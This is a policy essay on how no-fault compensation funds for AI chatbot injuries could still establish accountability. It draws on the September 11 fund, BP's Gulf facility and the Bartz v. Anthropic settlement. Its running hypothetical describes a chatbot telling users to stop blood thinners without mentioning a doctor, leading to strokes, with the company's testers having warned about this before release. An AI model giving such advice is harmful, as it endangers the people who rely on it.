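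A bigger difference is that the British, Dutch and Australian governments paid large sums only after a court, a parliament or an inquiry had established that they were at fault, and most people already knew who was to blame. A no-fault AI scheme would start paying before anyone had established fault. If 400 people like Ellen had strokes after following the same chatbot's advice, the company could keep saying the advice was sound, as the Post Office did about Horizon, while the scheme paid them all.

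## Can a compensation scheme also hold someone responsible?

In a 2005 paper on the September 11 compensation fund, Gillian Hadfield suggests two ways Congress could have paid the families without asking them to give up on accountability. Congress could have dropped the waiver, so that families could take the money and still sue. Or it could have set up a forum with the essential powers of a lawsuit, where judges could compel testimony and documents, hold short public trials and declare whether anyone had broken a legal duty.

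### Taking the money and still suing

Critics of dropping the waiver worry that people would collect twice. Hadfield gives two ways to prevent this. Suppose Ellen takes her $230,000 from a scheme, then sues and wins $600,000. The court could subtract the $230,000, so that the company owes her only $370,000. Or the company could pay the full $600,000, and Ellen could return $230,000 to the scheme. She ends up with $600,000 before legal fees either way, but subtraction lets the scheme cover more than a third of the company's bill. A scheme meant to hold companies responsible should use repayment.

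AI companies probably have little reason to support a fund that doesn't end the lawsuits, which makes a waiver politically useful. But a federal judge later observed that the cap on the airlines' liability would have been ample protection by itself. An AI law could cap damages without requiring victims to waive their right to sue, although a low cap would leave few lawyers willing to take their cases.

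Waivers can also cover more than people expect. Some firefighters' families sued Motorola over radios that had failed to transmit the order to evacuate the towers. The court held that they had given up those claims by applying to the fund, even though Congress had not limited Motorola's liability. A waiver in an AI scheme could at least be limited to the companies that pay the levy.

Under a narrower waiver, claimants could give up only the right to sue for money. The September 11 law barred suits "for damages", and Hadfield argues that this may have left families free to ask a court to declare that a company had broken its duty. They could have used discovery in such a case to get evidence from the company. But injury lawyers usually work for a share of the damages, and these cases would have produced none. Federal courts are also reluctant to hear cases that ask only for a ruling on past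 conduct. An AI scheme using this option would need to pay the lawyers, as the vaccine programme does, and the legislature would need to tell courts to accept the cases.

Voluntary entry has a legal advantage as well as a moral one. Hadfield notes that 39 state constitutions have "open courts" clauses, which typically guarantee a remedy for injuries, and that courts in Florida, Oregon and Texas have used theirs to strike down limits on injury suits. The US Supreme Court has not decided whether the federal Constitution requires a reasonable substitute when a legislature abolishes the right to sue. A state scheme that people can decline avoids most of the risk of being struck down.

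How voluntary a scheme is depends on how it presents the choice. Zimmerman (2010), in *Funding Irrationality*, draws on experience as a deputy special master of the September 11 fund to argue that claimants often choose badly. Some accept a small fixed payment when an individual assessment offers more. Zimmerman describes an experiment in which 600 students compared photographs of two equally attractive men. Their choices split evenly until the researcher added a distorted picture of one man. Nobody chose that picture, but 75% now preferred the normal picture of the same man. A fund could similarly make its standard payment look generous by adding a slow and unpleasant option.

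### Who runs the fund and who pays

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP agreed, at the White House's urging, to a $20 billion compensation fund. Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the September 11 fund, ran the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which paid individuals and businesses. Unlike the September 11 fund, the BP fund was financed by the company responsible for the harm. But BP also paid Feinberg's law firm $850,000 a month while he told claimants he was independent.

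By February 2011 more than 86,000 claimants had signed releases promising not to sue BP or its partners, according to Claims Journal's *BP Claims Fund Could Face Revamping* (2011). Many had taken a quick payment, fixed at $5,000 for individuals and $25,000 for businesses. Until that month, Feinberg had not answered to any court or government agency.

Carl Barbier, the federal judge overseeing the spill lawsuits, then ruled that the facility and Feinberg were "not completely 'neutral' or independent from BP", Insurance Journal (2011) reported. He ordered BP to disclose in all communications that they were acting on its behalf. Claimants also had to be told that they could consult a lawyer and could join the lawsuits if they refused a final payment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US judge*. Barbier thought the facility was clearly acting to benefit BP by requiring the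 release, which protected every other company that might be liable for the spill, according to Courthouse News.

Barbier accepted that BP may have delegated decisions on individual claims to Feinberg, and he left Feinberg in charge. The main faults were that claimants were giving up lawsuits on terms that suited BP, and that they might have thought a neutral official had written those terms. In 2012 the Justice Department announced that an outside review had also found errors affecting about 7,300 claimants, who would receive more than $64 million extra.

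The company at fault can pay for a compensation scheme without hiring its administrator. Janet Cooper Alexander describes a special compensation court that House Democrats proposed after September 11. The president would have nominated its judge for a five-year term, subject to Senate confirmation, and its fund could have taken money from potential defendants as well as the government. Republican leaders rejected the plan. Such a court would have been more independent than the Gulf facility, but probably slower to set up, since the Gulf facility opened four months after the spill. Political appointment also carries risks, as the dispute over the vaccine programme shows.

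It is harder to charge the firm at fault when fault is disputed. BP was clearly responsible for much of the spill, and federal law made it liable without proof of negligence, but a chatbot company would contest almost everything. The scheme could instead pay Ellen from a general levy and then sue the company, as the 2024 proposal for an EU fund suggests.

A compensation fund could pay victims and then sue the company responsible, as insurers routinely do. After September 11, Congress let insurers that had paid for destroyed property sue the airlines, but families who had taken money from the federal compensation fund could not. A fund that sued could insist on making the settlement terms public, as the states did with Meta. But officials might prefer a confidential settlement with an industry they deal with regularly, so the law would have to ban confidential terms.

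Letting claimants ask for a hearing seems cheap by comparison. Hadfield reports that 69% of the September 11 death claims and 47% of the injury claims involved a hearing, and that hearings rarely lasted more than two hours. Running the whole fund cost $87 million, just over 1% of what it paid out. The percentage is that low because the awards were so large and Feinberg's office donated more than 19,000 hours of work. The fund cost about $15,600 per successful claim to run, or roughly a tenth of a $150,000 award. Hearings about whether a chatbot caused a stroke would probably take longer than hearings about a death in the World Trade Center.

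### Finding out what went wrong

In aviation, compensation is separate from fact-finding. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes the probable cause. It can compel documents and testimony, and it usually invites the airline and the manufacturer to help. Families seek compensation from the airline or its insurer, or in court. On international flights, a treaty makes the airline liable for up to about $200,000 a passenger even if it wasn't negligent, and for more unless it can show that it wasn't to blame. In the European Union, airlines must make a first payment to a bereaved family within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to it. The payment is not an admission of liability.

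Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, although its investigators' factual findings can be used as evidence. The rule encourages companies to cooperate, but it also leaves the question of who owes what to people who know less about the crash. An AI investigator would involve the same tradeoff. If Ellen could use its conclusions in court, the company's engineers would say as little as possible. Keeping the conclusions out of court would get the public a better explanation, but Ellen would have to prove much of it again. Letting courts use the facts but not the conclusions seems a reasonable compromise.

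An official inquiry can also leave private companies out, as the inquiries into September 11 largely did, and the 9/11 Commission did not aim to assign individual blame. In 2003, in lawsuits brought by victims' families, a federal judge ruled that the airlines, the World Trade Center's owners and operators, and Boeing all had duties to the victims, including screening passengers adequately and building cockpit doors that could resist forced entry. The ruling came before any trial, and it could not have come from the compensation fund.

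Hadfield told Silsby that the real issue is who gets to decide whether to assign blame. So in Hadfield's proposed forum, unlike an ordinary inquiry, a committee of claimants and their lawyers could demand documents and testimony, within limits that judges set. Hadfield doesn't want to reproduce ordinary litigation, and points to a suit over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing that had not reached trial after 11 years. Congress could instead have fixed a budget for the forum, as it did for the commission, which started with $3 million and ended with $15 million.

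The plan's weakness is that its short public trial would probably get longer. A company facing a public finding of wrongdoing would want its own witnesses, time to prepare and a right of appeal, and courts would probably insist on some of this.

Forcing a company to hand over documents may be easier in AI cases than in most others. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that courts should treat the log of a person's exchanges with an AI as the main evidence of what went wrong, and that developers should have a duty to keep these logs. Yao writes mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps that the user may never see. A claims office could demand the logs in every case at little cost. But Ellen's log shows only what the chatbot told her. To learn whether anyone had noticed the problem earlier, the office would also need the company's test results and internal messages. It would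 have to keep other users' medical conversations private, and the company would claim that much of the rest was a trade secret.

### A claims process that a lawsuit produced

The copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* led to something close to a compensation scheme, which a court had to review for fairness. Authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on their books was lawful, but that downloading millions of books from pirate libraries was not, at least on the evidence so far. Two months later, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before costs and legal fees.

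The settlement works a lot like a scheme with a payment table. A list of 482,460 books determines who is eligible, the payment is the same for every book, and a special master decides disputes between claimants, with no appeal.

At first Alsup would not approve it. He feared that the lawyers were making a deal behind the scenes that they would force "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. He gave preliminary approval later that month. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) explains what he checked:

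- Whether the lawyers knew enough to set a price. They had taken dozens of depositions and gone through hundreds of thousands of pages.
- Whether the amount was reasonable given the risks. At trial each book could have won anything from $150,000 down to $200, or nothing, and the usual award is $750.
- Whether the lawyers had sold out their clients. No money could go back to Anthropic, and the lawyers would be paid only as the authors were.
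- Whether the authors would understand the offer. Alsup made the lawyers remove a "guarantee" of payment from the notice, along with wording that discouraged people from contacting the court.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, postponed final approval in May 2026 to learn more about why some authors objected, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026). Some had called the payments a "pittance". She approved the settlement on July 20. By then claimants had come forward for 91.3% of the books, and authors and publishers had withdrawn only 1,802 books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She also let two people leave the settlement after the deadline, including a Spanish speaker in Mexico who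 had had a stroke.

The judge's biggest change was to the lawyers' pay. They first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million, and she allowed about $101.5 million (Authors Alliance, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, 2026). That is about 7% of the fund. Some law firms have appealed, but only over the fees (Mealey's, *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic*, 2026).

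The claims rate is unusually high, since Zimmerman reports that more than 90% of people in class settlements never claim their money. But, as with the Post Office's high acceptance rate, it doesn't show that the authors were satisfied. The court's test was also narrow, because a judge can accept or reject a settlement but can't order a better one. Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection, including a request for a trial, and gave each objector only a couple of minutes at the hearing. The process was neither quick nor transparent. According to the official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected in the week of November 23, 2026, 27 months after the lawsuit began, and would cover about 70% of each award. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that the administrator still listed seven books as disputed although author and publisher agreed on the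 split.

The public still learned more from the lawsuit than it would have from a claims office. Alsup's ruling on the pirated books is public, the court unsealed some filings in January 2026, and Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of the authors' books. The authors can still sue over anything the company's models produce and anything it does later. But no jury decided whether Anthropic had knowingly broken the law.

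Injury claims wouldn't fit this model easily. Equal payments made sense because Anthropic had done the same thing to every book, while strokes and suicides differ in cause and severity. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a huge asbestos settlement with its own payment schedule, partly because people who were already ill and people who might become ill had interests that were too different. A legislature could still borrow the court's checks by requiring a judge to hear objections and approve an AI scheme's payment table and release before anyone signed away a claim.

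### Two schemes for the same injuries

Suppose 1,000 people a year claim compensation for chatbot injuries, and 600 of them qualify for an average of $150,000. The figures in this example are invented, though they are roughly guided by the $15,600 it cost to administer each successful September 11 claim.

Under a bare liability shield with a payment table, the law bars lawsuits against chatbot companies, and a claims office pays from a general levy. Ellen gets $230,000 after four months. The office's annual report gives the number of claims and the total paid but doesn't name any chatbot.

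The other scheme is a voluntary fund with public findings. Its director answers to a judge and has no ties to the companies. Ellen gets the same $230,000 after four months, or after eight if she wants a hearing, and signs no waiver. Any 50 people with similar claims can require an investigation, and 50 of the 400 people who claimed over Ellen's chatbot do. Investigators compel the company to hand over its records. Eighteen months after Ellen filed, they report that the chatbot had been telling people to stop taking blood thinners without mentioning a doctor, and that the company's own testers had warned about this before release. The fund has paid 240 of the 400 a total of $36 million. It sues the company, which agrees to repay $20 million under published terms.

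| Invented figures for one year | Shield with a payment table | Voluntary fund with public findings |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to 600 people | $90 million | $90 million |
| Checking 1,000 claims | $5 million | $5 million |
| 500 hearings | None | $5 million |
| Ten investigations | None | $15 million |
| Suing one company | None | $5 million |
| Total spending | $95 million | $120 million |
| Repaid by the company at fault | Nothing | $20 million |
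| Cost to the levy | $95 million | $100 million |
| Time to payment | 4 months | 4 months, or 8 with a hearing |
| What the public learns | Number of claims and total paid | What went wrong, who knew, and what the company repaid |

About 95% of the shield's spending reaches injured people, compared with 75% of the fund's. But other companies pay only $5 million more under the fund, because the company at fault covers most of the difference.

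Ellen can also read the report before deciding whether to sue, if the law pauses her filing deadline until the report is published. The families who joined the September 11 fund did not have that chance.

### Does this bring back the costs of lawsuits?

To a large extent it does. The fund spends $25 million more than the shield to give the same people the same money, and the table leaves out the lawsuits the fund still allows. Suppose 40 of the 600 people also sue, and the two sides together spend $500,000 on each case. That adds $20 million and lowers the share of spending that reaches injured people to 64%, before counting anything they win. If 120 people sued, the share would fall to 50%, Ball's estimate for ordinary tort litigation, and the fund would lose its cost advantage.

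The result therefore depends on how many people would sue after being paid. In the concert-shooting experiment, about half of respondents still recommended a lawsuit after a fund covered the whole loss, which would make the fund more expensive than the courts. Hardly anyone sued Virginia Tech after its fund paid, but a low cap on damages made suing there less attractive. The actual share for chatbot injuries is probably closer to Virginia Tech's, because lawsuits take years and many people who have already received $230,000 would rather not sue.

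The fund could also lose its case against the company. The levy would then have to cover the full $120 million, or more if the case went to trial. Alexander's analysis of the September 11 fund suggests that a scheme needs hardly any procedure if it pays everyone the same sum, but comes to resemble a lawsuit if it measures each person's harm. A company that expected to repay the awards would want to challenge each one. The law could make it wait to object until the fund sues, but that would only delay the argument.

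Delay is less of a problem than cost. Ellen's payment doesn't wait for the investigation, so a slow investigation delays only the explanation and the repayment. It would also delay her payment if the fund needed a finding of fault before paying, so a legislature should resist that requirement, however much it wants careless companies to pay.

Some of the cost can also be cut. Investigations account for $15 million of the extra $25 million, and hearings for only $5 million. Holding just three investigations a year would reduce their cost to $4.5 million, but people with unusual injuries would be even less likely to get an explanation. The full process would be excessive for someone who lost $200 because a chatbot gave the wrong refund deadline. A scheme could pay small claims straight from the table and keep hearings and investigations for deaths, serious injuries and faults that affect many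 people.
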